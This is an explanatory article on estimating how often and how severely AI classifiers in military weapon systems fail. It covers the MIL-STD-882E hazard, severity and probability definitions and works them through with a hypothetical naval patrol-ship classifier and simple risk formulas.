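# Estimating how often and how badly AI fails in safety-critical military systems

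## What counts as an unwanted event and how military safety boards define risk

System safety is the branch of engineering that deals with the accidents a system could cause, from development and testing through use to disposal. For each kind of accident, an assessor has to estimate how often it will happen and how much harm it will do. Armed forces have long applied system safety to ships, aircraft and munitions. They now have to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) programs that recognise objects in sensor images, steer unmanned vehicles, or suggest routes and targets to military staff. Most of these programs use machine learning, in which a computer derives its own decision rule from examples.

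The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, issued in May 2012 and amended in September 2023, sets the basic rules in the United States. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence purchasing, if a contract calls for the standard without naming particular tasks, the contractor must follow only the standard's definitions and general requirements. AcqNotes includes hazards from AI and autonomous weapons among those that engineers must assess under the standard.

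In an invented example, a navy runs 20 patrol ships in busy coastal water. Each ship meets 500 surface contacts a month, which are vessels picked up by its radar or cameras. A machine-learning classifier labels each contact civilian, friendly or hostile, which comes to 20 × 500 × 12 = 120,000 contacts a year across the fleet. The watch officer sees the label and the captain decides whether to shoot. The accident the navy wants to prevent is a ship firing on a civilian vessel that the classifier labelled hostile.

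### Hazard, mishap and unintended engagement

MIL-STD-882E defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury, damage or loss. It calls that event a mishap. On the patrol ships, the classifier's tendency to label a certain type of ferry as hostile is a hazard. This hazard exists from the day the ships sail, even if they never meet such a ferry. It usually won't lead to a mishap, because the ferry is out of range or the watch officer recognizes it through binoculars.

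A mishap need not involve a weapon. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) cites the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, in which a trained and experienced crew misread signals from the ship's own systems, with fatal results.

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack. The patrol ship's shelling of the ferry is an example. The term comes from the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), has the stated aim of minimising the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to such engagements. FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) reported at the time that the 2012 edition already listed causes ranging from human error and coding mistakes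 to jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations.

Most unintended engagements are also mishaps, since they hurt someone or damage something. A burst that falls short of the ferry and harms nothing is not strictly a mishap, but a navy should still record it. In the patrol-ship case, every firing on a civilian vessel counts as a mishap.

Confusing a hazard with a mishap distorts the numbers. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, imagine a learned algorithm that identifies objects correctly 90% of the time and has to tell a church steeple or a hospital tower from a missile launcher. They then speak of a 10% likelihood that it picks the hospital or church as the target. That step is too quick. The 10% takes in wrong labels of every kind, including launchers mistaken for churches, and a label is not yet a shot. With the same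 accuracy the patrol ships would collect 12,000 wrong labels a year, and nobody would expect 12,000 attacks on ferries. A fuller account multiplies four terms:

expected mishaps per year = N × c × f × s

N is the number of contacts (120,000), c is the share of them that are civilian, f is the share of civilian contacts that the classifier labels hostile, and s is the share of those mislabeled contacts that a ship fires on. The share f measures the hazard. Crews, rules and the tactical situation determine s.

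Changes in doctrine could raise s. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes revised US targeting principles that envision "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, a human initiates them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If practice followed the revised principles, there would be fewer checks to stop a wrong label from leading to a shot.

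The directive may also change. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, which *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) summarises. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of the Bloomberg story. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a dispute over what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition matters less for safety than it might seem, because the 2023 directive also covers semi-autonomous functions, including those on crewed platforms, and firing on a ferry counts the same whatever the weapon is called.

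Civilian harm is a separate term from mishap. The department added it to MIL-STD-882E in Change 1, issued on 27 September 2023. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reproduces the definition, which covers civilian casualties, and damage to civilian objects that are not military objectives, resulting from military operations during hostilities. As far as practicable, it also includes wider effects on the services that civilian life depends on. The event need not be unplanned, so if a commander attacks a lawful target and accepts that a nearby fishing boat will sink, the sinking is civilian harm but not a mishap. Change 1 also added civilian harm to the requirements that engineers must identify at the start and pass down to subcontractors. The plan behind the change listed features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch.

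### Risk as probability and severity

MIL-STD-882E defines risk as the combination of the probability that a mishap will occur and its severity if it does. It grades severity in four categories and probability in a series of levels. Neither measure is enough to act on alone, because a harmless fault may be acceptable even if it occurs daily, while a navy may refuse a system over a severe mishap that it expects once in decades.

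Civilian industry uses the same pair, but Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, find differences in the underlying definitions across road-vehicle standards. In ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for malfunctions, a hazard has to come from malfunctioning behaviour, and harm means physical injury to people. The industry therefore needed a second standard, ISO 21448, for cars that are dangerous because their requirements are incomplete or their sensors and algorithms are not good enough. The military definition covers both cases, so a classifier that mistakes ferries for warships is a hazard even if it runs as built on undamaged hardware.

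Koopman and Widen also observe that carmakers tend to judge hazards one at a time, and that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to calculate the net risk of the whole vehicle. Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers likewise rate the possible mishaps for each hazard. On the patrol ships, the same false label could result from fog, low sun, an unusual hull or a jammed transponder. Each of these four hazards might look tolerable on its own even if their combined risk is not, so someone also has to assess the total.

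The definition implicitly assumes that the probability stays constant over time, as Berzins (2021) points out in *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology*. This is a bigger problem in war than on the road, because the chance of hostile action differs greatly between peacetime and active conflict. Berzins and his colleagues found no formulation of risk analysis that allows for the change. In the patrol-ship formula, s would rise sharply at the outbreak of a war, and f might rise too if civilian captains started to sail without lights. Separate estimates for peace and war would help with this, but they do little about an opponent who studies the classifier and adapts to it, which is why Berzins lists a game-theoretic approach to risk among the open research questions.

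### The safety process and who runs it for naval weapons

The standard sets out eight elements, beginning with a plan and ending with the tracking of risk through the system's service life. The core of the work comes down to five steps, which AcqNotes' *System Safety* describes in part:

1. Engineers identify hazards to people, equipment, infrastructure and the environment over the system's whole life. For the patrol ships one entry would read "classifier labels civilian vessel hostile".
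2. They assess the risk. Each hazard gets a severity category and a probability level for the mishap that could follow, across all the modes in which the system can run.
3. They choose mitigations and estimate how far each would reduce the risk. Eliminating the hazard comes first, for instance by taking the "hostile" label away from the classifier. Failing that, they turn to a safer design, then to added safety devices, then to warnings, and last to procedures and training.
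4. They verify, by test or analysis, that the mitigations work and that the risk has fallen as they estimated.
5. A named official accepts the residual risk, meaning whatever is left, before the system exposes anyone to it.

Under the order in the third step, warnings and training can make a mishap rarer, but engineers cannot record it as eliminated however much of either they add. A navy that keeps the "hostile" label and trains its crews to double-check has reduced the risk, but it must still carry the remaining risk to the fifth step.

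According to *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a weapons programme's lead systems engineer, who works under the programme manager, must apply this method. The Department of Defense (2023) provides separate safety precepts for unmanned systems, including a part on safe machine learning.

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity (NOSSA), the Navy's technical authority for weapon system safety, then reviews naval weapons from outside the programme. It reviews combat systems through the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board and several specialist panels. The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), NOSSA's parent command, lists one panel dedicated to software safety. The patrol-ship classifier contains no explosive, but it would come before these bodies because its output feeds a decision to fire. A chart NOSSA presented in 2005 shows board members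 from the fleet, the sea and air systems commands, the Marine Corps, the Naval Safety Center and the bomb-disposal service. In November 2022 NAVSEA (2022) announced that it had placed both NOSSA and the board under a new safety directorate, whose executive director also chairs the board. The Army and the Air Force have their own boards, which wrote the Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014) jointly with the Navy's board.

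Accounts differ on how much these bodies decide. Nagy and Miller describe NOSSA as the organisation that certifies weapons as safe, and Berzins gives it responsibility for "making risk decisions on naval employment". But another NOSSA briefing from 2005 says the programme manager accepts the risk. The Navy and Marine Corps Public Health Center's *Weapon System Explosive Safety Review Board (WSESRB)* is consistent with that briefing. It says the centre sits on the board and makes recommendations to the systems commander or programme executive. The board examines the evidence and can challenge a weak case, but someone else accepts the residual risk.

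### Software without a written specification

Machine learning causes the most trouble in the fourth step of the process. Kroll and Berzins start from how engineers check ordinary software. Someone writes a specification, which states either what output each input should produce or what rules the program must follow. Verification means checking whether the program behaves as specified, and validation means checking whether the specification captures what the users need.

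Suppose the navy had written its classifier by hand, with the rule that a contact is hostile only if it sends no transponder signal, approaches at more than 30 knots and matches no ship in a civilian register. A tester can check each condition using simulated contacts that meet it and others that don't. If the program labels a ferry with a working transponder as hostile, it implements the rule incorrectly, and a programmer can find the faulty line. The rule itself is at fault if the program follows it correctly and still labels a ferry as hostile because the ferry is fast, has a dead transponder and is missing from the register.

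This division of blame is not possible for the learned classifier, because nobody has written down its specification. Its developers supplied labelled pictures and a training objective, a formula that scores how well the model's answers match the labels. The specification is whatever pattern those two things imply. When this classifier labels a ferry hostile, it violates no written clause. Kroll and Berzins ask, "Without an explicit specification, what does one validate or verify against?"

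The data cannot fill the gap completely, because any data set is finite and a patrol ship will eventually meet something the data doesn't include, such as a floating crane. Kroll and Berzins describe a classifier that has to choose among a fixed number of categories and meets an object that belongs to none of them. It will fail unless its designers provided a "none of the above" answer and a method that supports it. Even then, it is hard to bound how reliably the system will use that answer.

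Engineers can partly address this problem by specifying limits instead of behaviour. They define a region of permitted outputs and argue that anything the model learns within it is safe. Kroll and Berzins regard such claims as strong but say that they rest on assumptions that are difficult to validate and may not stay true. They do not treat hand-built rules as the safe alternative, because explicit rules can hide questionable assumptions about the world even though they make a system easier to verify. Data-driven systems are harder to verify, but an assessor can at least examine how the developers collected and labelled the data. Kroll and Berzins conclude that neither type has a complete assurance story, meaning a full argument that would convince a sceptical expert.

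Nagy and Miller describe the same obstacle for reviewers. The standard's process calls for a scrupulous check of the code for any sufficiently critical software function, and they consider such a check impractical for a learned function. They also count 31 root causes of AI failure and at least 15 weapon functions, which makes at least 465 combinations for NOSSA to consider.

### The Naval Postgraduate School study

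Kroll and Berzins, who taught computer science at the Naval Postgraduate School, made the most direct public attempt to solve NOSSA's problem. Their project ran through 2021 with funding from the school's Naval Research Program. Berzins names the topic sponsor as the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division, represented by Bruce Nagy, the engineer who wrote with Miller, while the later report lists the naval aviation command NAVAIR. The Navy wanted guidance on how to understand the likelihood of unwanted events in systems with AI and how to make risk decisions about using those systems.

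The team studied how hazard analysis for AI differs from that for explicitly programmed systems, and which countermeasures might work. It searched the literature, discussed earlier publications in a seminar of faculty and students, and had students examine possible mitigations in case studies. On 31 December 2021, Berzins reported that the state of the art in safety assessment of systems with AI components was "not sufficient for Navy needs". The team found no effective mitigation for several of the hazards. The full report followed in December 2022.

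This was a judgement about methods by three faculty researchers (Berzins, Kroll and Armon Barton) and their students. It was not based on counts of failures in naval weapons, so it gives no estimate of how often such systems fail. It also describes the methods of 2021, so in 2026 it is best read as history.

The standard has changed less than the technology. Change 1 addressed civilian harm but not the problem of learned specifications. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a departmental working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. A decision on a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, was still pending at that time. An Air Force supplement of May 2026 still cited Change 1, and the standards catalogue GlobalSpec listed it as the current version in June 2026.

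## How severity is graded

MIL-STD-882E defines severity as the size of the harm a mishap could do. An assessor considers injury to people, damage to the environment and financial loss, then places the mishap in one of four categories.

| Category | Death, injury or illness | Environmental damage | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
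| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | At least one lost work day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | No lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

A mishap needs to meet only one criterion to fall into a severity category. A mishap that could kill a single sailor is catastrophic even if it hardly damages the ship, and so is one that hurts nobody but destroys a $12 million radar. Under MIL-STD-882E, the monetary loss includes repairs, replacement, clean-up, the cost of injuries and any known fines. These thresholds date from 2012, and Change 1 seems not to have altered them, since Hales does not list the severity table among its revisions.

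A hazard's severity category affects how the system should be designed. A function is "safety-critical" if its failure would lead directly to a catastrophic or critical mishap. Under the standard, programmes should avoid relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone for hazards in those two categories. In the patrol-ship example, a false "hostile" label could lead the ship to shell a ferry and kill someone, so the navy should not rely on training alone to reduce that risk.

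### Grading the mishap instead of the model's error

The severity of a wrong label depends on the situation. Suppose the classifier labels a trawler hostile. If the trawler is 20 miles away and heading home, nothing happens. If it is half a mile away at night, in a week when small boats have been attacking patrol ships, the captain may fire on it and kill its crew. The severity of the opposite mistake varies just as much, because an attack boat labelled civilian might turn away or sink the ship.

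Assessors grade the severity of a mishap that could credibly follow from the hazard. The severity table refers only to what a mishap "could result in", so they have to judge which outcomes are credible. Grading the average outcome would understate the severity, because most wrong labels do no harm. The worst imaginable outcome isn't a useful guide either, since almost any fault on a warship could lead to war through a long enough chain of events. Assessors can also enter several mishaps for one hazard, each with its own probability. For example, the navy might list a warning shot that injures a deckhand as marginal and a direct hit on the wheelhouse as catastrophic.

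The watch officer will probably notice the error, which makes a mishap rarer but should not lower its severity grade, because a shell fired despite the officer's check does the same damage. To reduce severity, the navy has to limit the damage a wrong shot can do, for instance by restricting the gun to short bursts.

The severity of a whole application's failures also depends on its setting. *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) distinguishes systems whose predictions support decisions that profoundly affect people's lives from systems that make many low-consequence predictions. An image-recognition method could belong to either group, depending on whether it sorts holiday photographs or classifies contacts detected off a coast.

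### Damage before anyone can intervene

It is fairly easy to bound the damage from one shell, but harder for a system that can keep firing. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a paper for the US think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes a measure called damage potential, which is the damage a weapon could do between when it starts to behave wrongly and when a human operator can correct it.

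Damage potential depends on the task, the surroundings, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach, and how long people take to stop it. Scharre compares an intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of ordnance with a small drone armed with a pistol. Even if both were fully autonomous, the bomber could do far more harm before anyone intervened.

The delay before someone can correct a failing weapon depends on the form of human control. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval before each further attack, so an operator who sees it hit the wrong target can refuse the next one. A supervised weapon continues until someone realises that something is wrong and halts it. Nobody can correct a fully autonomous weapon during its task. Scharre warns that a stop control may be of little use in practice. In his example of a self-driving car, an attentive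 driver can use the brake at low speed, but for an inattentive driver in dense motorway traffic it offers "merely the illusion of control".

Scharre sets this out in words. A simple formula for the number of wrong attacks would be:

wrong attacks = n × min(r × t, m)

In this formula, n is the number of units that fail together, r is the number of attacks each unit makes per minute, t is the number of minutes before someone stops them, and m is the number of attacks each unit has ammunition for. The "min" takes the smaller of the two values, because a unit stops attacking when someone halts it or when it runs out of ammunition, whichever comes first.

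Take a single automatic gun that can engage two targets a minute and has ammunition for 30 engagements. A sailor standing beside it cuts the power after one minute. The gun makes two wrong attacks. Now take 50 identical drones with four missiles each, which attack once every two minutes. Their operators need ten minutes to understand the problem and reach every drone. By then each drone has used all four missiles, and the fleet has made 200 wrong attacks. If the operators could stop the drones in two minutes, the total would still be 50. (All these figures are invented.)

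A real case supports the part of the argument about delay. Defense One (2015) describes how a Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. The operators were physically at the system and could disable it before it shot down any more, which limited the number of deaths. Without that access, they might have needed a software "kill switch", which works only if the communications link survives and the weapon still responds to commands.

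### One fault in many units

The factor n is the most distinctive part of Scharre's argument. Mechanical parts tend to wear out at different times, but copies of the same software share the same flaws. He therefore asks armed forces to consider how much damage all the weapons of one type operating at the same time could do together.

A shared fault makes the worst mission more severe without changing the average number of wrong attacks, though it is easy to misread as raising the average. Suppose each of the 50 drones has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given mission, and a faulty drone makes four wrong attacks. If the failures are independent, about one mission in 20 will include a faulty drone. If all the drones share one fault and one trigger, they will fail together on about one mission in 1,000 and make 200 wrong attacks. The average is 0.2 wrong attacks per mission in both cases.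 An assessor who examines one drone and multiplies by 50 will get the average right but miss the possibility of 200 wrong attacks in a single mission.

Scharre gives an example of a shared trigger from a system without machine learning. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line and all their onboard computers shut down. The air force nearly lost the aircraft. Scharre's source is a retired general's remarks on television, so the details should be treated with some caution. The case still shows why the trigger matters as much as the flaw, because every aircraft had to cross the same line. If a drone fails only when it detects a rare type of hull, the fault will affect only the drones that encounter one, and the figure of 200 becomes an upper limit.

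On the 20 patrol ships, a captain decides on every shot, which prevents a rapid series of attacks across the fleet. But the shared fault could last for weeks. If a ferry company introduces a new design that the classifier labels hostile, every ship will have the problem until somebody connects the reports. The navy can then correct all 20 ships with one software update, provided the update does not introduce another fault.

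Scharre says that autonomous weapons generally did not exist when he wrote. He reasons from aircraft, cars and ordinary software, and gives no count of failures. An assessor can use his argument to decide which quantities to ask for, but needs other sources for their values. His argument also shows a limit of the severity table, which places both a gun that kills two people and a fleet that kills 200 in category 1.

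### Cost-weighted scoring of a classifier

Developers usually report a classifier's accuracy, the share of its labels that are correct. Accuracy counts every error equally. *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models* (Werner, Schumeg and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by US Army armaments engineers, describes a "safety score" that accounts for the consequences of errors.

The score applies to a classifier that gives a yes-or-no answer, such as "hostile" or "not hostile". Each answer has one of four outcomes. The classifier can correctly label a vessel hostile (a true positive) or harmless (a true negative), label a harmless vessel hostile (a false positive), or miss a hostile one (a false negative). Experts estimate the loss from each outcome. Dividing each estimate by the sum of all four gives weights that add up to one.

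A hypothetical test shows how weights can reverse a ranking. Two classifiers each examine 1,000 contacts, of which 50 are hostile. The experts assign a loss of 0 to a correct label, 1 to a false "hostile" label and 10 to a missed hostile vessel.

| Result | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 980 | 960 |
| Harmless vessels labelled hostile | 10 | 38 |
| Hostile vessels missed | 10 | 2 |
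| Accuracy | 98% | 96% |
| Total loss | 110 | 58 |

Classifier A makes half as many errors as classifier B but causes nearly twice the loss, because it misses ten hostile vessels while B misses two. B is the safer choice whenever missing a hostile vessel is more than 3.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

That conclusion depends on the share of hostile contacts in the test, which was one in 20. If the fleet met only 12 hostile vessels among its 120,000 contacts a year, then at the same error rates A would produce about 1,260 false alarms and miss two or three hostile vessels. B would produce about 4,800 false alarms and probably miss one or none. A missed vessel would have to do about 1,800 times as much harm as a false alarm for B to be the safer choice. Even that ratio could be reasonable, since very few false alarms end in a shot and a missed attack boat may well sink a ship.

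The weights therefore have to include the chance that an error leads to harm. Werner and colleagues suggest deriving them from the risk criteria in MIL-STD-882E, so that they depend less on expert opinion. Severity categories alone would not work for the patrol ships, because shelling a ferry and losing the ship are both catastrophic. The two errors would get equal weights, and A would again rank higher because it is more accurate. Someone still has to estimate how often each error leads to a mishap.

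Converting the losses into weights that add up to one also discards their absolute size. Losses of $1 and $10 give the same weights as losses of $1 million and $10 million. The score can help a navy choose between two classifiers for the same job, but it cannot show whether either is safe enough to use.

Johnson's presentation reports a student's simulations of a ship that uses a laser against a swarm of drones, with machine-learning models that predict whether the ship will win. In 35 runs where the ship shot at the closest drone first, the least accurate of three models was right 77% of the time, and all eight of its errors were false predictions of defeat. The most accurate model was right 86% of the time, but it twice predicted victory when the ship lost. A commander who trusted such a prediction might have stayed to fight. If a false prediction of victory is more than 2.5 times as harmful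 as a false prediction of defeat, the least accurate model is safer than the most accurate one.

These numbers are too small to support a general rule, since the difference between two dangerous errors in 35 runs and none could easily be chance. In 34 runs with another tactic, in which the ship shot at the armed drone first, the most accurate model also made the fewest dangerous errors. Still, the example shows that developers should report the two kinds of error separately, because readers cannot work them out from the accuracy figure.

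### Escalation, failed defence and near misses

Some of the harms that worry navies most don't fit naturally into the severity table, and escalation between states is the clearest example. Suppose a patrol ship fires by mistake on another country's coast guard cutter, injures nobody and does $60,000 of damage. The mishap is negligible by the table, but the other government may still send warships. Scharre lists civilian casualties, the killing of friendly forces and unintended escalation in a crisis as possible results of a weapon's failure. Escalation may not require a shot, since a government could also react to a false intelligence report, such as the one about a Chinese vessel in 2026.

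Engineers have little basis for estimating how a foreign government will respond, and that response could change from one week to the next. A navy could avoid having to predict it by grading unintended shots by their target, so that any shot at another state's vessel counts as catastrophic, whatever the damage. The rule would overrate some harmless incidents in calm times, but it would keep the most dangerous incidents out of the lowest category.

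A different difficulty is whether to count failure to defend the ship as a safety failure. When the classifier misses an attack boat, the enemy does the damage deliberately, so an assessor might treat it as a combat loss instead. The standard gives some support for counting it, because its definition of a safety-critical function covers failure to operate as well as incorrect operation. Johnson's presentation also cites a study of safety risks in air and missile defence aids that gives labelling a hostile threat as non-hostile as an example of failure. Another option is to count the failure under reliability, for which Werner and colleagues would use a separate set of weights based on how far a failure prevents the system from completing its mission. If the safety team counts only wrong shots and the reliability team counts only missed threats, each can improve its own figures by making the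 other's worse.

A collision-avoidance system on the F-16 fighter shows one way to settle the priorities in advance. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, report that the system's designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". The system, which contains no machine learning, takes over from the pilot only at the last moment before the aircraft would hit the ground, and Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots. Its designers could put its main purpose last because a pilot whom the system fails to help is no worse off than a pilot without it. The same reasoning would apply to the patrol ships only if the watch officers kept looking for attack boats themselves, because officers who had come to depend on the classifier would be worse off when it missed one.

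Assessors grade severity before an event by what could happen, but after a near miss they may be tempted to grade only what did happen. A ship that aimed its gun at a ferry and held fire has harmed nobody, yet grading the event as negligible would ignore the best available warning of a catastrophic mishap. MIL-STD-882E does allow for such evidence in general terms. If experience after fielding shows that a risk is higher than people thought, an official must accept the revised risk.

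That requires somebody to report the event. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes a draft from May 2026 under which military and contractor personnel could report AI incidents. The draft would cover events in which a system causes unintended harm or "could foreseeably cause" it, which would include near misses. A navy could then give each event two grades, one for the actual harm and one for the harm that could credibly have followed. The ferry incident would be negligible on the first and catastrophic on the second. The navy would also need a threshold for the top grade, such as a crew aiming a weapon. Otherwise thousands of false labels a year could receive that grade, and the few serious incidents would be hard to find among them.

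### A simple scale or a longer one

The four categories have survived partly because people can agree on them. Two assessors may disagree over whether a wrong shot would kill 3 people or 30, but they will quickly agree that it could kill someone, which is enough to require the strictest treatment. With a longer scale, a programme under pressure could more easily argue for rating a mishap one step lower. A common scale also lets officials compare a gun, a truck and a satellite. To preserve this, the Department of Defense working group that reviewed the standard required any replacement to have a compatible risk matrix. According to Hales, the group identified 31 outside standards, found only one worth a full evaluation and rejected it in December 2022, partly because its matrices were optional and inconsistent with the existing one.

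The argument for extending the scale is that it barely distinguishes between armed AI systems. Almost any function that influences a weapon could kill one person, so almost all of them fall into category 1, where a single gun gets the same grade as 50 drones. The table also has no criteria for escalation or for the loss of services that civilians depend on. If an island loses its only ferry, the table counts only the price of the boat.

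A navy could deal with this before a new edition comes out, because the standard permits alternative definitions if they derive from the existing tables and the service formally approves them. Any revision would come in stages, according to an October 2024 Department of Defense briefing.

For now, it is probably better to keep the four categories and record a few facts beside them, including the largest number of wrong attacks possible before someone could stop the system, the number of units with the same model, and whether the target could belong to another state. For a false "hostile" label from the patrol ships' classifier, the entry might read: "Catastrophic; one burst before the captain can stop the gun; 20 ships share the classifier; foreign coast guard vessels present."

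## How frequency is defined and counted

After grading a mishap's severity, an assessor has to estimate how often it will happen. MIL-STD-882E sorts these estimates into six probability levels. The main text of the 2012 edition describes each level in words, once for a single item and once for a whole fleet. An appendix gives example numerical bands as non-mandatory guidance.

| Level | Single item | Whole fleet | Example band |
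|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to happen often in its life | Happens continuously | 1 in 10 or more |
| B Probable | Will happen several times in its life | Will happen frequently | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 |
| C Occasional | Likely to happen at some time in its life | Will happen several times | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 |
| D Remote | Unlikely but possible in its life | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | 1 in a million to under 1 in 1,000 |
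| E Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it won't happen | Unlikely but possible | Under 1 in a million |
| F Eliminated | Cannot happen | Cannot happen | None |

Under the standard, representative data on how often a mishap happens are generally preferable to a judgement in words. Assessors use the verbal descriptions when no such data exist.

The Probable and Occasional bands each span a factor of ten, but the Remote band spans a factor of 1,000, so a weapon could become 500 times more dangerous and stay at the same level. A committee chose these bands, according to a NOSSA briefing that lists the same ones for the previous edition of the standard. There were too few levels to move by a factor of ten each time, so the committee jumped from one in 1,000 to one in a million. The one-in-a-million figure came from the munitions field, where it had seemed unapproachable, and was not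 a measurement of what people will tolerate.

Other agencies attach very different probabilities to similar words. Hobbs and Li compare the military levels with NASA's, whose lowest level, "not likely", covers probabilities up to 20%. A mishap with a 6% chance is "not likely" on NASA's scale but "Probable" on the military one.

### Exposure

A frequency of "one in a million" has no meaning without a unit of exposure, such as contacts, flight hours or years. Exposure is the amount of use over which an assessor counts failures. The appendix to MIL-STD-882E defines frequency as the actual or expected number of mishaps divided by a specified exposure. It gives examples of exposure, including the life of one item, missile firings, flight hours, systems fielded, miles driven and years of service, but does not specify which to use.

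In a bulletin, the US Air Force's Center of Excellence for Airworthiness counts aircraft mishaps per flight hour or per sortie (one flight by one aircraft). The center also asks engineers to look for probabilities that rise or fall over time.

The most useful unit for measuring failure frequency is one that the number of failures rises in proportion to. For the patrol ships' classifier, that unit is the contact. If a ship moves from a quiet coast to a strait with three times the traffic, the hourly failure rate measured on the coast would be too low by a factor of three. The rate per contact would still hold, provided the strait has a similar mix of vessels.

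### Risk as a compound Poisson process

A simple mathematical model of risk needs only a rate, an exposure and a range of possible losses. In *Software Safety Demonstration and Indemnification*, Hegna (2019) argues that MIL-STD-882E mixes two meanings of risk, one of which is this model, known to mathematicians as a compound Poisson process. Hegna, a retired safety engineer and critic of the standard, describes his text as a memoir without peer review. The model is not controversial, and insurers use it to estimate their total claims.

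In the model, mishaps arrive at random at an average rate λ per unit of exposure. Over an exposure t, the expected number of mishaps is λt, and the chance of exactly k mishaps is:

P(k) = e^(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!

If mishaps occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one during exposure time t is 1 − e^(−λt). When λt is small, this is close to λt, so engineers often use "frequency" and "probability" interchangeably. The approximation becomes inaccurate as λt approaches 1, because λt is the expected number of mishaps, which, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.

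Each mishap also causes a loss of random size. It might be a damaged mast or 30 deaths. Averaging over the possible losses gives:

expected loss = λ × t × mean loss

In the standard's terms, λ corresponds to the probability of a mishap, and the distribution of losses corresponds to its severity. Users of the standard place each in a band and look up the pair in a matrix rather than multiplying them.

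Failures with the same average loss can differ greatly in variance, which measures how widely the total loss can swing. In this model, the variance is λ × t × the mean of the squared loss. The fleet of 50 drones makes 0.2 wrong attacks per mission on average, whether the drones fail independently or all together. If they fail independently, λ is about 0.05 and each failure causes four wrong attacks, so the variance for one mission is 0.05 × 4² = 0.8. If they fail together, λ is 0.001 and each failure causes 200 wrong attacks, so the variance is 0.001 × 200² = 40, which is 50 times larger.

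Two assumptions may not hold. The first is that λ stays constant, which Berzins doubted for weapons that pass from peace to war. The second is that mishaps occur independently. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how, in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two friendly fighters over the Red Sea within about a minute. One missile hit and the crew ejected, while the other missed. The ship had also targeted a third fighter but did not fire at it. Confusion in one control room caused all three errors, so a compound Poisson model should count them as a single event with a large possible loss.

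### From a false label to a wrong shot

The patrol ships' classifier examines 120,000 contacts a year. Suppose it puts a false "hostile" label on 1 contact in 1,000. The navy can then follow those labels through each check (all the rates are invented):

1. The classifier produces 120,000 × 0.001 = 120 false hostile labels a year.
2. Watch officers miss 5% of them, so 6 a year reach the captain as hostile contacts.
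3. Later checks, such as a radio call and the captain's own look through binoculars, miss 1% of those 6. The fleet fires on 0.06 civilian vessels a year, or one about every 17 years.

In the formula N × c × f × s, the 1 in 1,000 is c × f, because it is a share of all contacts, not just civilian ones. The two checks together give s = 5% × 1%, or 1 in 2,000. The navy would need a large test to support the 1 in 1,000 figure, and the 5% depends on how alert the officers remain after months of mostly correct labels.

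If false labels arrive as a Poisson process and each has the same independent chance of ending in a shot, the shots also follow a Poisson process, with λ = 0.06 a year. The expected number of such mishaps across the fleet over 20 years is 1.2. The chance of none is 30%, of exactly one 36%, and of two or more 34%.

To estimate the expected deaths, suppose 70% of the wrong shots harm nobody, 25% kill two people and 5% hit a crowded ferry and kill 30. The mean loss is 2 deaths per mishap, so the navy should expect 0.12 deaths a year, or 2.4 over 20 years. Ferry hits account for three quarters of those deaths. Limiting the gun to short bursts near ferry routes might therefore save more lives than modestly improving the classifier.

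The calculation is weakest where it multiplies the miss rates of the two checks, because this assumes that the later checks fail no more often on the false labels the watch officer missed than on any others. Suppose instead that 1 in 20 of the falsely labelled contacts is in thick fog, and that the officer misses all of these and no others. The later checks miss one in five of the contacts in fog and none in clear weather. Across all 120 false labels, the officer still misses 5% and the later checks would still miss 1%. But the fleet now fires on 120 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1.2 civilian vessels a year, 20 times as many as in the first calculation. A navy that measures each check separately, and never the checks together in bad conditions, would not notice the difference.

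### The same estimate in five bands

The original estimate of 0.06 mishaps a year can fall in any of the five numerical bands above "Eliminated", depending on the unit.

| Exposure | Expected mishaps | Numerical band |
|---|---|---|
| One contact | 0.0000005 (5 in 10 million) | E Improbable |
| One ship for one month | 0.00025 | D Remote |
| One ship for one year | 0.003 | C Occasional |
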